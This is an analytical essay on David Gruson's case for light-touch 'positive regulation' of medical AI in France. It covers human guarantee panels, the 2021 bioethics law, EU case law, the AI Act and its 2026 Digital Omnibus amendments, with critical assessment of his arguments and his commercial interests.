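# David Gruson's case for "positive regulation" of AI in healthcare

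## David Gruson and what he means by positive regulation

David Gruson is a French health administrator who has argued since 2017 that hospitals and doctors should adopt artificial intelligence quickly, under human supervision, with few new laws and many professional standards. He calls this positive regulation (*régulation positive*). He mostly has in mind decision aids, such as software that reads a scan, a mammogram or an image of the retina and proposes a diagnosis or treatment to a doctor. The French debate over such tools is largely about timing. Advocates of precaution want safeguards in place before a technology spreads, even while its harms are uncertain. Gruson thinks that delay also harms patients, and that strict national rules would drive patients towards foreign tools. Some of his proposals later shaped an opinion of the national bioethics committee and the bioethics law of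 2021.

### Career and interests

Gruson trained at the École nationale d'administration, the school for senior French civil servants, and at the national school of public health. According to his biography on the website of the CCNE, France's national advisory committee on bioethics, he advised the Prime Minister on health and on support for dependent people from 2010 to 2012, then ran the university hospital of La Réunion until 2016. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that he became *délégué général*, or head of staff, of the Fédération hospitalière de France, the French hospital federation, in February 2016. He left in September 2017 and that month launched Ethik-IA, which began as an informal group of researchers, algorithm specialists and care professionals who wanted to write workable rules for medical AI. In 2018 he also co-led the CCNE's working group on AI and robotics with the computer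 scientist Claude Kirchner. The group's conclusions contributed to the opinion that he has cited ever since to support his proposals, so the opinion is not a fully independent endorsement.

He has a commercial interest in the subject. In mid-July 2019 he joined Jouve, a French digital services company later called Luminess, where he directed the health programme. He told members of parliament about the move that September, at a bioethics bill hearing transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2019). Three years later he signed *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé* as both Luminess's health programme director and cofounder of Ethik-IA. In it, he wrote that Luminess digitises university hospitals' medical records, helps the hospitals choose AI projects, and supports them on a component called "positive ethical regulation". Ethik-IA helps hospitals and professional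 bodies build supervision schemes, and in February 2022 it launched a label for them with the Digital Medical Hub of the Paris public hospitals.

Gruson published his core proposals in 2018, before he joined Jouve and when, by his own account, Ethik-IA had no money. Since then he has been recommending a kind of supervision that his own organisations help to supply.

### Soft law, hard law and prior control

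Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Intelligence artificielle et santé, les propositions d'Ethik A* (2018) placed the new initiative in the narrow space between total deregulation and excessive precaution. Xavier Breton, the chairman of a parliamentary inquiry, called it a "third way" at a session that October, and Gruson immediately adopted the phrase. The session's transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 38* (2018), is the fullest statement of his position.

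Gruson gives his own definition of positive regulation in *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation* (2019), an article for the nursing journal *Soins*. Positive regulation is meant to let digital innovation spread "in a spirit of openness and coherence with ethical values". It relies mostly on good-practice recommendations instead of what he calls *droit dur*, or hard law.

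Hard law consists of binding statutes and regulations enforced by courts or fines, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Soft law consists of guides, standards and recommendations that steer conduct without being binding. A current French example is the guide to AI in care that the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the public body that evaluates care and issues good-practice recommendations, wrote with the data protection authority, the CNIL. The two bodies adopted it on 18 November 2026. CNIL's *IA en contexte de soins* presents it as help for professionals and care organisations that want to use AI lawfully and safely. Frapin (2026) explains in *IA en santé* that the guide gathers rules from scattered texts and answers practical questions, such as who must validate an AI-drafted report, without creating new obligations.

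Prior control is a separate check or authorisation that a product must pass before anyone may sell or use it. For medical devices in the EU, its visible sign is the CE mark. Gruson does not propose to abolish it. He told the 2018 inquiry that when he bought MRI machines as a hospital director, the manufacturer had to guarantee a technical check before sale and repeat it afterwards. For software, that check can go deep into the code. He wanted to add quality control in use, to check whether the tool still gives medically sound answers a year later and whether its users supervise it closely enough. However, he opposed adding a French authorisation to the European one, and in 2019 he argued that a December 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice already forbade it.

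### The five keys

Ethik-IA published its draft standard, five "keys" for regulating AI and robots in healthcare, in February 2018. Gruson reprinted the full text in *Soins*.

It opens with information and consent. Doctors must tell patients beforehand that an AI system will play a part in their care, and the system may never replace the patient's consent. The text allows for special arrangements, which Gruson explained at the 2018 hearing would loosen current practice in some cases and add protection in others. Because an algorithm can set out a range of possible treatments and shorten the time between decisions, doctors might seek consent early, including for options that never arise. For frail or disabled patients, he wanted more protection through wider use of the "trusted person", a role in existing French law, who could help the patient form a view of the algorithm's proposal.

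Human guarantee (*garantie humaine*) is the centre of the scheme. Under it, people regularly check care options proposed by an AI system, picking some cases deliberately and others at random, and any patient or professional can ask for a second look by a human doctor. Gruson later specified that supervision belongs at critical points and not at every step, because checking every step would stop the software from improving. Professionals, patients and designers have to work out together which points are critical for a given tool.

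Another key is to grade the rules by the sensitivity of the data. Ethik-IA tested this with the Imagine institute, a genetic disease centre at the Necker hospital in Paris, and in July 2018 they presented a draft standard for genomic data. The draft proposed a "perimeter of sensitivity", a zone with stronger computer security where researchers could combine genomic and clinical data much more easily. Gruson complained that French law prevented data managers who were not clinicians from using clinical data in AI research on genetics. So grading, as he uses it, can mean tightening a rule or relaxing it in return for better security.

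On jobs, the keys leave the ethical duties of each health profession in force whatever tools its members use. Employers should anticipate the effects on working conditions as far as they can. Part of the efficiency gains from AI must also fund training, help with the transition and new occupations.

The last key is supervision by an independent external authority, which examines what users have done to respect the other principles, commissions regular studies of AI's effects on care and supports research on regulation. This is the least deregulatory of the five keys and the vaguest. The text does not identify the authority or give it any power to punish.

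### Two changes to statute

Gruson argued that France could apply nearly all of this under existing law. He asked parliament for two additions. One would extend doctors' duty to inform patients, so that patients learn of an algorithm's role before treatment. The other would write the principle of human guarantee into law and allow medical algorithms to be used only under human supervision.

He had several reasons for leaving the rest to recommendations under HAS. With the GDPR and its own rules, France already had one of the most elaborate data protection systems in the world. A general principle would let people who know a given ward or speciality devise their own checks. Legislation is also slow. At the 2019 hearing he pointed out that parliament revises the bioethics law every seven years, while the technology changes much faster. He therefore proposed that researchers and professional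 bodies develop the supervision tools and that an independent body validate them ("why not HAS?"). Hospitals would then get help adopting them. He also suggested a role for AFNOR, the French standards organisation. To keep up the pressure, he suggested that the government report to parliament every year on whether supervision panels existed, whether training was growing and whether ministries were funding research.

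An obvious weakness of a recommendation is that a hospital can ignore it. Serge Uzan, vice-president of the national medical council, spoke at the same 2019 hearing in a personal capacity and said the bill didn't address AI thoroughly enough. He said doctors would have to explain algorithms that nobody had trained them to understand, and then be responsible for the decision. Gruson answered that innovators would lose some freedom each time the text was made stricter. If members wanted more protection, he said, they could put the words "human guarantee" into the law itself.

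### The human guarantee college

The instrument most closely associated with Gruson is the human guarantee college, a panel that reviews a sample of past cases. A hospital or a health district can set one up. Its members include doctors, other care staff and patient representatives.

Every two or three months, the panel's members take 20 or 30 files in which an algorithm delivered a diagnosis. They select some by set criteria, such as medical severity or known risk factors, and others at random. They review each file afresh and ask what the team would have done without AI. The panel can then investigate any differences between the human and AI answers. It can also report adverse events, and its records show how the tool has behaved over time. These records matter for software that keeps learning after installation, since it may come to differ from the version that passed the checks before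 sale.

The college also looks for three ethical risks that Gruson described to the inquiry. The first is that a doctor shown a proposal presented as 99% certain may become a button-pusher, free to disagree in law but not in practice. The second is that the patient's consent can weaken in the same way. Gruson compared this to Netflix, whose recommendations he is free to refuse but mostly follows. The third is that learning systems set aside outlying data, so a medical system tuned to the average may serve patients who differ from it badly.

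At the stated rate, such a panel reads between 80 and 180 files a year. If a tool made an error in one case out of a hundred, a random batch of 30 files would have about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one error, and a full year of 180 files would have about an 84% chance. Targeted selection improves the odds. Even so, the design seems better suited to catching a broad decline in performance than rare errors, and evidence is needed to establish whether working colleges catch either.

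Gruson paired the college with a check that works before treatment, which Ethik-IA developed with the Société française de télémédecine. If a doctor seeing a patient doubts an algorithm's proposal, they consult a more specialised colleague remotely. The colleague's opinion helps the doctor assess the proposal more independently. Gruson expected algorithmic diagnosis to become the default worldwide sooner or later, and thought French specialists could then sell human verification to health systems abroad.

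### What he refused in 2018

Some campaigners wanted developers to publish their code. Gruson called this a dangerous confusion. He argued that a company or research centre that had spent millions of euros on a diagnostic tool would have to give it away, quite possibly to a less scrupulous operator, and that patients would gain nothing from reading the code. He accepted, however, that the technical checks before sale should cover the code.

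He also opposed creating a new authority for the ethics of algorithms. He feared that it would cover every sector without knowing any of them well, and that it would take a long time to recruit staff, settle in and open its first files. He told the inquiry that even six months of institutional preparation could do France irreparable harm, but he gave no evidence for this strong claim. The practical argument for HAS, which already existed and had medical expertise, is easier to accept.

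Gruson found liability more difficult, though he thought existing law covered most accidents. If a robot or an algorithm causes harm in normal operation, the user is liable, whether that is a doctor in private practice or a hospital. If the product malfunctions, the producer is liable under a French law of 1998 that transposed a European directive of 1985. But he admitted that the 1998 law leaves a gap. Its development-risk defence protects a producer from liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on the market. A learning algorithm can change so much in use that its maker could plausibly plead this defence, and the victim would then get no compensation.

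He still advised parliament not to close the gap alone. No such accident had yet happened, and he thought a purely French regime for machine learning would isolate the country and deter developers. He proposed instead a European no-fault scheme that would compensate victims without requiring them to prove anyone's fault. Governments would adjust the terms as real claims came in. He left open whether insurers' contributions or public money would pay for it.

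By 2024 he took the danger more seriously. Heard and Gruson (2024), in *IA et Santé*, wrote that the first medical uses of generative AI had shown that such damage was far from theoretical. They looked to the revision of the European directive then under way, which would make it easier for victims to prove a defect. It would also let member states, within limits, hold producers liable despite the development-risk defence. Under Gruson's 2018 advice, a patient harmed in the meantime would have borne the loss alone.

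### A call for public policy

Gruson wrote the 2024 text, a note for the think tank Terra Nova, with Mélanie Heard, who leads its health section. He had earlier advocated legislative moderation, but the note asks the state to do a great deal. Heard and Gruson observe that AI was spreading quickly through French healthcare with little public policy to govern it. This had given local teams freedom, but it had also led to uneven supervision and unequal access between regions and income groups. They thought the principles were settled and the remaining problem was scale.

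Their ten proposals include a strategic council under the health minister that would bring together public authorities, patients, care providers and AI companies. An observatory would track where AI is used and how it affects access, quality and cost, and would report at least once a year.

Their funding proposals depend on what a tool is for. Administrative software should pay for itself. Tools that improve the organisation of care could get favourable tariffs, as day surgery once did in France, and prevention tools would receive dedicated public money only if evaluators found real health gains. They wanted five pilot care pathways to start in January 2025, each in about ten areas, and estimated the cost of the first two years at around €300 million. In the breast cancer pathway, an AI system would give a first opinion on the mammogram, a remote specialist radiologist would confirm it, and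 the existing second reading would stay in place.

They also wanted human guarantee colleges, or similar bodies, in every hospital and in local networks of community practitioners, with participation counting towards official quality indicators. The state would pay for the medical time spent on supervision. This programme would enlarge the market for Ethik-IA, which by then had worked on supervision with the Saint-Joseph hospital in Paris, a dental health association and a teleradiology company.

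Gruson is not arguing for deregulation, and he has also welcomed binding rules from the EU. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, he called the AI Act, the EU's general regulation on AI, a major advance. He approved of its penalties and of how it made human oversight enforceable against both designers and users, and he praised it for leaving some flexibility so that innovation could continue. Heard and Gruson went further and told readers to drop the idea that Europe had "over-regulated" medical AI, since American rules were converging on the same duty of oversight, though they warned that a new president could undo the American rules with a signature.

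The health ministry has since created an advisory committee on the use of AI in health, which somewhat resembles the council Heard and Gruson proposed. It first met on 18 November 2026. According to Teston (2026) in *IA en santé*, its members are organisations of community practitioners, hospital federations and France Assos Santé, which represents patients. Its tasks include identifying priority uses and organising the monitoring of algorithms already in use. Heard and Gruson had wanted AI companies to be included. The ministry did not make them members, to prevent conflicts of interest, but they contribute to the preparatory work and sit on the executive committee to which the advisory committee reports.

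## His argument that strict rules would do more harm than good

At the October 2018 hearing of the Assemblée nationale, Gruson argued that French patients were already suffering because the health system used data and software badly. He prefers soft law because he thinks strict rules on AI would have prolonged that suffering while protecting patients from dangers that had mostly not yet appeared.

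### Three risks in falling order

He asked members to picture the risks as a three-level pyramid, with the most important at the top. He put too little innovation there, calling it the main ethical risk of digital technology and AI in healthcare. The second risk was that over-regulation would encourage professionals and patients to use tools designed outside France and the EU, beyond the reach of French ethical rules. He put the risks of AI itself last. These are delegated decisions, weakened consent and the neglect of individuals in the collective interest, which the human guarantee college is meant to catch. As an example of such neglect, he imagined a system that stops offering a very expensive treatment to people at the end of life because that is more efficient.

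This order is unusual because only the lowest level concerns what the technology does to patients. It also mixes how bad a risk is with how likely it is. Gruson said that the dangers of AI existed but were only potential, whereas anyone could already observe the harm from slow adoption.

He then asked what the "opportunity cost" of over-regulation would be, meaning what France would give up by choosing it. If a rule delays a useful tool by a year, for example, the harm to every patient whom the tool would have helped in that year counts against the rule. On this view, a rule is worth having only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes.

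The full argument has six premises:

1. French patients suffer now because the health system makes poor use of data and digital tools.
2. Wider use of data and AI would reduce that harm.
3. Strict rules would delay this wider use.
4. The harms of AI itself are still mostly potential, and human supervision can control them.
5. Strict French rules would also push people towards foreign tools that France cannot supervise, so the rules would protect patients less than they seem to.
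6. Access to the foreign tools would depend on money, which would weaken health insurance based on solidarity.

Gruson concluded that parliament should legislate with "moderation", which is reasonable if all six premises hold. But he never said at what point a rule becomes excessive, and he was himself asking for two new legal duties. The opportunity-cost test can separate good rules from bad ones only if someone applies it to each rule separately and estimates the delay it would cause.

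### Dialysis and the cost of delay

Gruson's main example of present harm was chronic kidney failure. Patients with severe kidney failure need a transplant or dialysis, which cleans the blood. Dialysis in a specialised centre takes three sessions a week and disrupts work and family life. Gruson said that home dialysis or a transplant was often better for patients' health and quality of life, and he had raised the alarm about this with Renaloo, a patients' association. He blamed a payment model that overvalued sessions in the centres. Health authorities could use data to find the problem by comparing, area by area, how many people have kidney failure with how many get home dialysis or a transplant. They could then investigate the areas where the figures look wrong.

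This example shows avoidable harm, but it is weak evidence that regulating AI causes harm. Gruson told the inquiry that the analysis did not need very elaborate AI, only a way to put the relevant public health data side by side. Rules on diagnostic algorithms would hardly affect that. Better data would not have changed the tariffs either. The government had to change them, and by Gruson's account it had begun to do so through a national health plan and the social security financing bill, so part of the remedy was hard law.

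He also cited telemedicine, where a working payment model came ten years after the legal framework.

His best reply is that rules about data also hold back AI. He complained at the same hearing that France had excellent databases that were not connected. The health insurance system's administrative records were separate from clinical data such as the scans stored in radiologists' practices. He suggested supplying data to the planned Health Data Hub, a secure national platform, on the basis of presumed consent, which French law already used for organ donation. If strict consent rules keep such data apart, over-regulation does prolong harm. This saves part of his argument, but it supports easier access to data within a secure system and has little bearing on how strictly France should regulate a tool that reads scans.

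Gruson gave a stronger example in April 2024, at a city hearing recorded in the Mairie de Paris' *L'IA et la santé* (2024). He said that AI-assisted mammography was tripling the number of breast screening appointments in Aveyron, a rural department, because the radiologist no longer had to be on site. This gain does come from AI, but local teams were already using the tool under existing rules. To complete the argument, he would need an example of a similar tool that a particular rule had delayed, and an estimate of how many patients lost out as a result.

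### The retinal image sent to America

Gruson illustrated the risk that patients would turn to foreign AI with the example of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that he said affected half of people with type 2 diabetes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised its first algorithm for detecting the disease. Gruson imagined a French patient whose doctor suspects retinopathy and suggests seeing an ophthalmologist. The patient instead asks for the image of their retina and emails it to the American company whose algorithm is known for its reliability, bypassing the French health system. Access would also depend heavily on people's means, which Gruson saw as a real threat to the solidarity behind French social security.

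The actual American test does not fit this story very well. As the American College of Physicians reported in *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the software, IDx-DR, analysed images from one specific model of retinal camera and gave the result to a physician. The result came with advice to repeat the test in 12 months if it was negative, or an instruction to refer the patient to an eye care professional if it was positive. If the French doctor's suspicion was right, the patient would probably have seen an ophthalmologist anyway.

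The test was also less reliable than imagined. The FDA reviewed a study of 900 patients before it authorised the device, according to *FDA clears AI-based device to detect diabetes-related eye problems* in the trade magazine CLP. The software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without it, so it missed about one affected patient in eight.

The FDA's review matters more to Gruson's argument than the error rate does. His leading example of foreign innovation had to pass that review before sale, so a strict check did not stop the United States from innovating first. Gruson can accept this because he never opposed the European check, only an additional French one, and a single FDA decision opens the whole American market. But his example then supports avoiding duplicate checks, not making the remaining check lenient.

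CLP described the device as the first authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. If the human supervision that Gruson wanted in French law meant a specialist rereading every image, France would be stricter than the United States, and by his own reasoning patients would have more cause to look abroad. He avoids this problem by matching the amount of review to the risk. In the 2024 hearing at the Mairie de Paris, he described a plan in Ajaccio for people to recheck a random 25% of trauma imaging cases, but he favoured rechecking every mammogram.

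The claim about solidarity is also incomplete. A patient who pays for an American test still contributes to French health insurance, so the scheme loses no income, at least at first. The immediate problem is unequal access, which a French company would also cause if it charged for its tool. Heard and Gruson recognised this in 2024, when they warned that weak public support would leave room for private paid services that erode fair access. This problem calls for public funding of useful tools, wherever they come from.

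### From foreign algorithms to a "Netflix of AI in health"

Gruson has repeated the warning about foreign tools for years. When he launched Ethik-IA, Le Quotidien du Médecin mentioned the risk that excessive precaution would let AI develop elsewhere. In October 2018, the newspaper reviewed his book *La Machine, le médecin et moi* and reported that he thought France trailed the American and Chinese technology giants and feared it would soon have to accept their solutions. A few months later, Gruson wrote in *Soins* that if France's position was too closed, professionals and patients would turn to tools that France could not regulate ethically.

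At the Assemblée nationale in September 2019, he linked the warning to data protection. He said that people would turn to tools designed outside the GDPR, and that France could not guarantee in advance that these were ethical. He had just announced that he had joined Jouve, which he described as a French-owned company with data centres in France. Jouve stood to gain if hospitals preferred French suppliers.

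In July 2024, Heard and Gruson warned that a "Netflix of AI in health" was probably only months away. Gruson had used Netflix in 2018 to illustrate how consent can erode, but here it stood for a foreign platform that would let patients bypass French professionals. Heard and Gruson reasoned that digital technology makes the borders between health systems porous, and that French people are less and less reluctant to use tools from abroad. They also argued that every delay in deploying AI in France deprives some patients of a chance of better care.

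Their most concrete worry was about medical records. Generative AI was becoming good enough to summarise a patient's whole file, and they expected this to be a key issue within a year. A company that supplies such summaries has some influence over what a doctor notices. So they wanted France to treat control of the systems that process hospital files, pharmacy records and the national medical record as an urgent priority. They proposed a French alternative, Dalvia, which La Poste's health branch was developing with the AI company Mistral and the cloud provider NumSpot. Early hospital tests suggested that it saved each doctor more than an hour a day. Dalvia's supervision scheme came out of Ethik-IA's labelling process, so Gruson again had an interest in what he was recommending.

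In 2018, Gruson expected over-regulation to drive people abroad. The 2024 note rejects the idea that Europe has over-regulated medical AI and attributes the danger to too little state support for European tools. This explanation is more plausible, but it doesn't support the claim that strict rules do the damage. Gruson had not entirely given up his earlier argument, though. In April 2024, he told the Mairie de Paris hearing that positive regulation meant making sure the European framework did not block innovation, which he called a daily fight.

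### How far European rules reach

European law covers foreign suppliers better than Gruson's warnings suggest. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) on medical devices, a company that offers a device online to someone in the EU must meet European requirements. So must a company that keeps its device outside the EU but uses it commercially to diagnose someone in the EU over the internet, even free of charge, which is very close to the retinal example. Manufacturers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, who can share liability for defective devices. To protect public health, a member state can order an online provider to stop. The EU adopted these rules eighteen months before Gruson's 2018 testimony, but they did not apply until May 2021.

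A French hospital therefore cannot escape the European requirements by buying an American diagnostic device. Avoiding the rules through foreign tools is mainly a problem where people use those tools directly, and Gruson's argument is stronger there. A French authority will rarely know that a patient has emailed an image to another continent, and a company with no business in Europe may ignore an order to stop. The European Union rules also depend on a device's intended purpose, so a chatbot offered as a general assistant may fall outside them even though people ask it about their symptoms. *Une IA à la place du médecin ?* (Yophy, 2026) reports that many French people turn to AI by reflex with health questions.

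Still, people can open a chatbot whatever parliament decides about hospital software. Strict rules would drive people to chatbots only if they kept out a French tool that people would have preferred. Gruson's 2018 testimony to the Assemblée nationale makes this doubtful. He said France could not compete in general-purpose AI because foreign companies were too far ahead. He wanted French teams to build the best algorithms for specialities such as radiology and ophthalmology, and these algorithms would plug into general systems that might be designed elsewhere. This is a sensible industrial strategy, but it accepts much of the dependence on foreign platforms that he later warned about.

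Imported tools also raise a medical concern. At the 2019 Assemblée nationale hearing, Serge Uzan pointed out that developers may have tested an American algorithm on women whose diets and past treatments differ from those of European women. He wanted information on the origins of the patients whose data went into each algorithm. This would help France judge foreign tools, but it would demand more of developers.

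### Observed harm and potential harm

Gruson's contrast between observed and potential harm is the part of his argument that has held up least well. In October 2018 he could say that there was no known case of damage from a purely learning algorithm, but he also said that the technology had not yet reached that stage, so the absence of injuries showed very little. The comparison was also uneven, because poor use of data was causing observable harm while AI's ability to reduce that harm was largely as hypothetical as its dangers.

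Gruson himself gave a reason to distrust a clean record. He warned the inquiry that AI might improve the health system so much that general satisfaction would stop people from noticing the ethical risks becoming real. He could answer that human guarantee colleges exist to catch such slow changes. That is a good reason to add checks after sale, but it doesn't justify lighter checks beforehand.

He has since updated both sides of the comparison. In 2024 he and Heard accepted that damage from medical AI was far from theoretical. At the Mairie de Paris hearing he said that about ten uses of image recognition were now mature and that the systems were 94 to 96% reliable. He acknowledged that a 5% error rate adds up over 100,000 examinations, where it would mean 5,000 wrong diagnoses. But he said that patients in a French emergency department picked at random currently have a low chance of getting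 an immediate trauma diagnosis with 95% reliability. Charles Gorintin, technical director of the health insurer Alan, added that human doctors are sometimes less accurate than the software.

This argument is better than the one from 2018 because Gruson compares AI's errors with the errors and gaps in existing care. Settling it would require knowing how accurate the local doctors are, how many patients currently get no timely diagnosis, and how many of the software's mistakes human reviewers catch in time. Gruson did not give these figures at the hearing. They will also vary from place to place, so a rule that does little harm to patients in a hospital with several radiologists could do much more in a rural clinic with none.

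## French and EU law, and the case for more caution

### The ethics committee's opinion of 2018

Gruson's approach first won official backing in *Avis 129*, which the ethics committee CCNE adopted after a plenary session on 18 September 2018, ahead of the revision of the bioethics law. The committee called a blocking regulatory approach unethical. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CCNE se méfie de l'intelligence artificielle*, the committee wanted to use enforceable law as little as possible and to rely on soft law overseen by HAS. Its two firm conditions were human supervision whenever digital tools play a part in someone's care and telling patients beforehand when AI is involved. The newspaper's headline described the committee as wary of AI, so the opinion could also be read as cautious.

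Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Régulation positive de l'intelligence artificielle en santé* explains that Parliament would write the principle of human guarantee into the bioethics law, and soft law would put it into practice.

This matches Gruson's programme almost point for point. He told the Assemblée nationale inquiry in October 2018 that the working group he had co-led had supplied much of the opinion's section on digital technology and AI, so the opinion isn't independent support for his ideas.

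### What article 17 requires

Article 17 of the bioethics law of 2 August 2021 covers medical AI. Gruson quoted its main provisions in his 2022 article. A health professional who decides to use a medical device whose algorithm learned from large amounts of data must make sure the patient knows about it and, where relevant, is told the resulting interpretation. The professionals involved must know the device is in use and have access to its results and the patient data behind them. Designers must make sure users can understand how the algorithm works.

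The words "human guarantee" appear in the bill's explanatory memorandum and impact study, not in the article itself. Gruson thought those documents were the right place for a general ethical principle. The articles of the law could then state its practical consequences.

He also summarised article 17 as obliging every designer and user to set up human supervision of AI in real use, but the provisions he quoted require less. A hospital could comply with them by informing every patient, showing doctors every result and buying only explainable software, without ever rechecking a past case. Gruson admitted that parliament had defined the duty to supervise less precisely than the duty to inform. He had sought both duties in law, and got the duty to inform patients but only parts of the duty to supervise.

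### The 2019 dispute over certification

Members of parliament had heard objections to the bill two years earlier, at the Assemblée nationale hearing of 4 September 2019. Serge Uzan found the bill's treatment of algorithms rather casual. He said that algorithms were sometimes riddled with bias and that many were black boxes that users would treat as oracles. He wanted them made safe before they reached doctors, with guarantees like those for medicines, through certification or labelling. But he also called AI essential to research and warned against turning data protection into a Maginot Line.

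Thibault Bazin, a member of the committee, said the article lacked the virtues Gruson saw in it and was unlikely to win people's trust. He asked which body should certify algorithms and what would happen to those that were not strictly medical devices.

Gruson thought the bill was balanced and repeated that each tightening would reduce the capacity to innovate. He answered the worry about black boxes by comparing them to his car, saying that he does not really know how it works but can tell when it doesn't. The comparison is weak for diagnosis, where an error such as a missed tumour can go unnoticed until the disease progresses.

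Kirchner, who co-wrote the CCNE report and led the working group with Gruson, agreed that overly strict legislation would stop France from innovating. But he did not entirely agree with Gruson about certification. He wanted France to be able to audit digital systems, especially medical ones, and then certify them, as the aviation industry does.

Uzan and Gruson agreed that HAS was the right body to oversee medical AI, but differed on whether it could block a product before it went on sale. Gruson said it could not, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in December 2017 that no national system of prior authorisation could be added to the CE mark. That case concerned software that helps doctors prescribe. Gruson extended the ruling to diagnostic algorithms, which he said was his own opinion.

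### How far the court's ruling goes

The judgment, *Snitem and Philips France* (C-329/16), supports most of this reading. A trade association and a manufacturer had challenged France's requirement that prescribing software obtain a national certification. The court held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even if it never acts on the body. Under the directive then in force, a device with a CE mark could circulate throughout the EU without another certification. The same reasoning applies at least as well to software that proposes a diagnosis from a patient's scan, so Gruson's extension is sound.

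But he did not mention the ruling's limits. The court looked at software function by function, and only the medical functions need the CE mark and benefit from its protection. That leaves Bazin's second question open. For example, a hospital program that only manages appointments is not a medical device, so the ruling does not stop France from regulating it.

The ruling also concerns access to the market, so it does not stop France from deciding what to pay for. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices leaves the organisation and financing of care to national law. For example, Gruson's 2022 article reports that in October 2020 HAS added human guarantee to the self-assessment grid for AI devices whose makers want public reimbursement. France can therefore ask makers for evidence before it pays, and it can encourage voluntary labels such as the one Ethik-IA later launched. But it cannot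 make Uzan's certification a condition of sale for a device that already has the CE mark.

### What the AI Act asks of medical AI

The EU could impose the stricter prior control that France could not, and did so in the AI Act of June 2024. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device before sale. Software that informs a diagnosis generally meets this test. The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, give users clear instructions, and show that the system is accurate and secure. A hospital that uses the system must monitor its performance and assign competent people to oversee it.

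Article 14 deals with human oversight. The maker has to design the system so that people can supervise it, and must either build the necessary measures in before sale or specify measures for the user to apply. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong;
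- interpret the result correctly, and disregard or reverse it if necessary;
- interrupt the system.

Gruson saw his own principle in the draft of Article 14, but the two only partly overlap. The article is mostly about giving a person the means to intervene while the system is running. It doesn't require anyone to review a sample of past cases, which is what a human guarantee college does. Other articles require makers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, but those duties fall on the company, not on a panel that includes patients.

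### Gruson's welcome for hard law

Gruson's interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, in which he called the Act a major advance, seems to date from mid-2023, when the Act was still a draft, because the interviewer presents the European Parliament's list of banned practices as news. The fines quoted in the interview, up to €30 million or 6% of turnover, also date from the draft stage. The final Act sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for forbidden practices and up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of most high-risk duties, including human oversight.

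Gruson approved of the list of forbidden practices, which included subliminal techniques and predictive policing, because he could imagine similar abuses in healthcare. He also praised the flexibility, or "elasticity", of duties that increase with the level of risk. His reservation was about enforcement, where he wanted European coordination to keep national authorities (the CNIL in France) from slipping into "pure regulation".

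Some of this fits his 2018 call for legislative restraint, which did not apply to European checks before sale or to the principle of human supervision. A single European rulebook also avoids the purely French regime he opposed.

His general arguments for soft law are much harder to reconcile with the AI Act. In 2019 he treated the GDPR as a reason not to regulate further. The AI Act added a long list of duties to those in the GDPR, with heavy fines, and he welcomed it without estimating what it would cost innovators. He still objects to extra French authorisations, but he no longer holds to his broader preference for recommendations over binding rules, at least at European level.

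### What the Digital Omnibus changed for medical devices

Gruson expected the Act to make human guarantee enforceable from 2025, but the main duties for medical devices will now apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the original date for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2027, by one year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The package took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

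Systems already on the market have much longer to comply. If a maker lawfully sells even one unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The amended article does not specify whether France's public hospitals count as public authorities. If they do not, an image-reading tool from 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly.

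The omnibus keeps medical devices within the Act. The European Parliament had wanted sector-specific laws to take priority over the Act for a wide range of products, but the final compromise made that change only for machinery. The Commission can still limit particular requirements where product law already protects people equally well, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. It may limit the human oversight requirement, but only if the overall level of protection does not fall. It cannot use this power to limit a hospital's own duties as a user.

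Three smaller changes also affect healthcare:

- Employers no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must take measures to support it, and need not guarantee any particular level.
- Makers of AI medical devices may test them in real-world conditions outside the supervised test environments known as regulatory sandboxes, subject to safeguards.
- AI that only assists users or improves efficiency does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

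Gruson said in 2023 that rapid innovation would probably force lawmakers to return to the Act, so a revision in itself is consistent with his view. Some critics think the omnibus was too timid. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act over-regulates high-risk systems and that the omnibus only bought time. This view is closer to Gruson's 2018 position than to his 2023 one.

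In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate revision of the medical device rules, which may bring a larger change. It would make device law the main regime for medical AI, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*.

### The case for safeguards first

After opinion 129, the CCNE wrote opinion 141, on AI in medical diagnosis, jointly with the national pilot committee for digital ethics. According to the CCNE, the Prime Minister had requested this work in a letter of 15 July 2019. So the government was already seeking more ethical advice on diagnostic AI when Gruson told parliament, seven weeks later, that the bill had found the right balance.

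In *Calling for credibility of digital regulations in Europe* (2026), the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) warned that the December 2025 proposal would stop safeguards such as human oversight from applying to medical devices. This is a serious problem for anyone who shares Gruson's views, because he has spent years promoting human oversight.

CPME also argued that trust may erode if lawmakers loosen the definition of personal data or make it easier for companies to train AI on health data. The EU negotiated its European Health Data Space, which will open health records to more uses, on the understanding that sensitive data would have strong protection. Gruson wants more health data to be available and tends to treat strict rules as the obstacle. CPME argued that people may share less if the rules are weak, which would also hold AI back.

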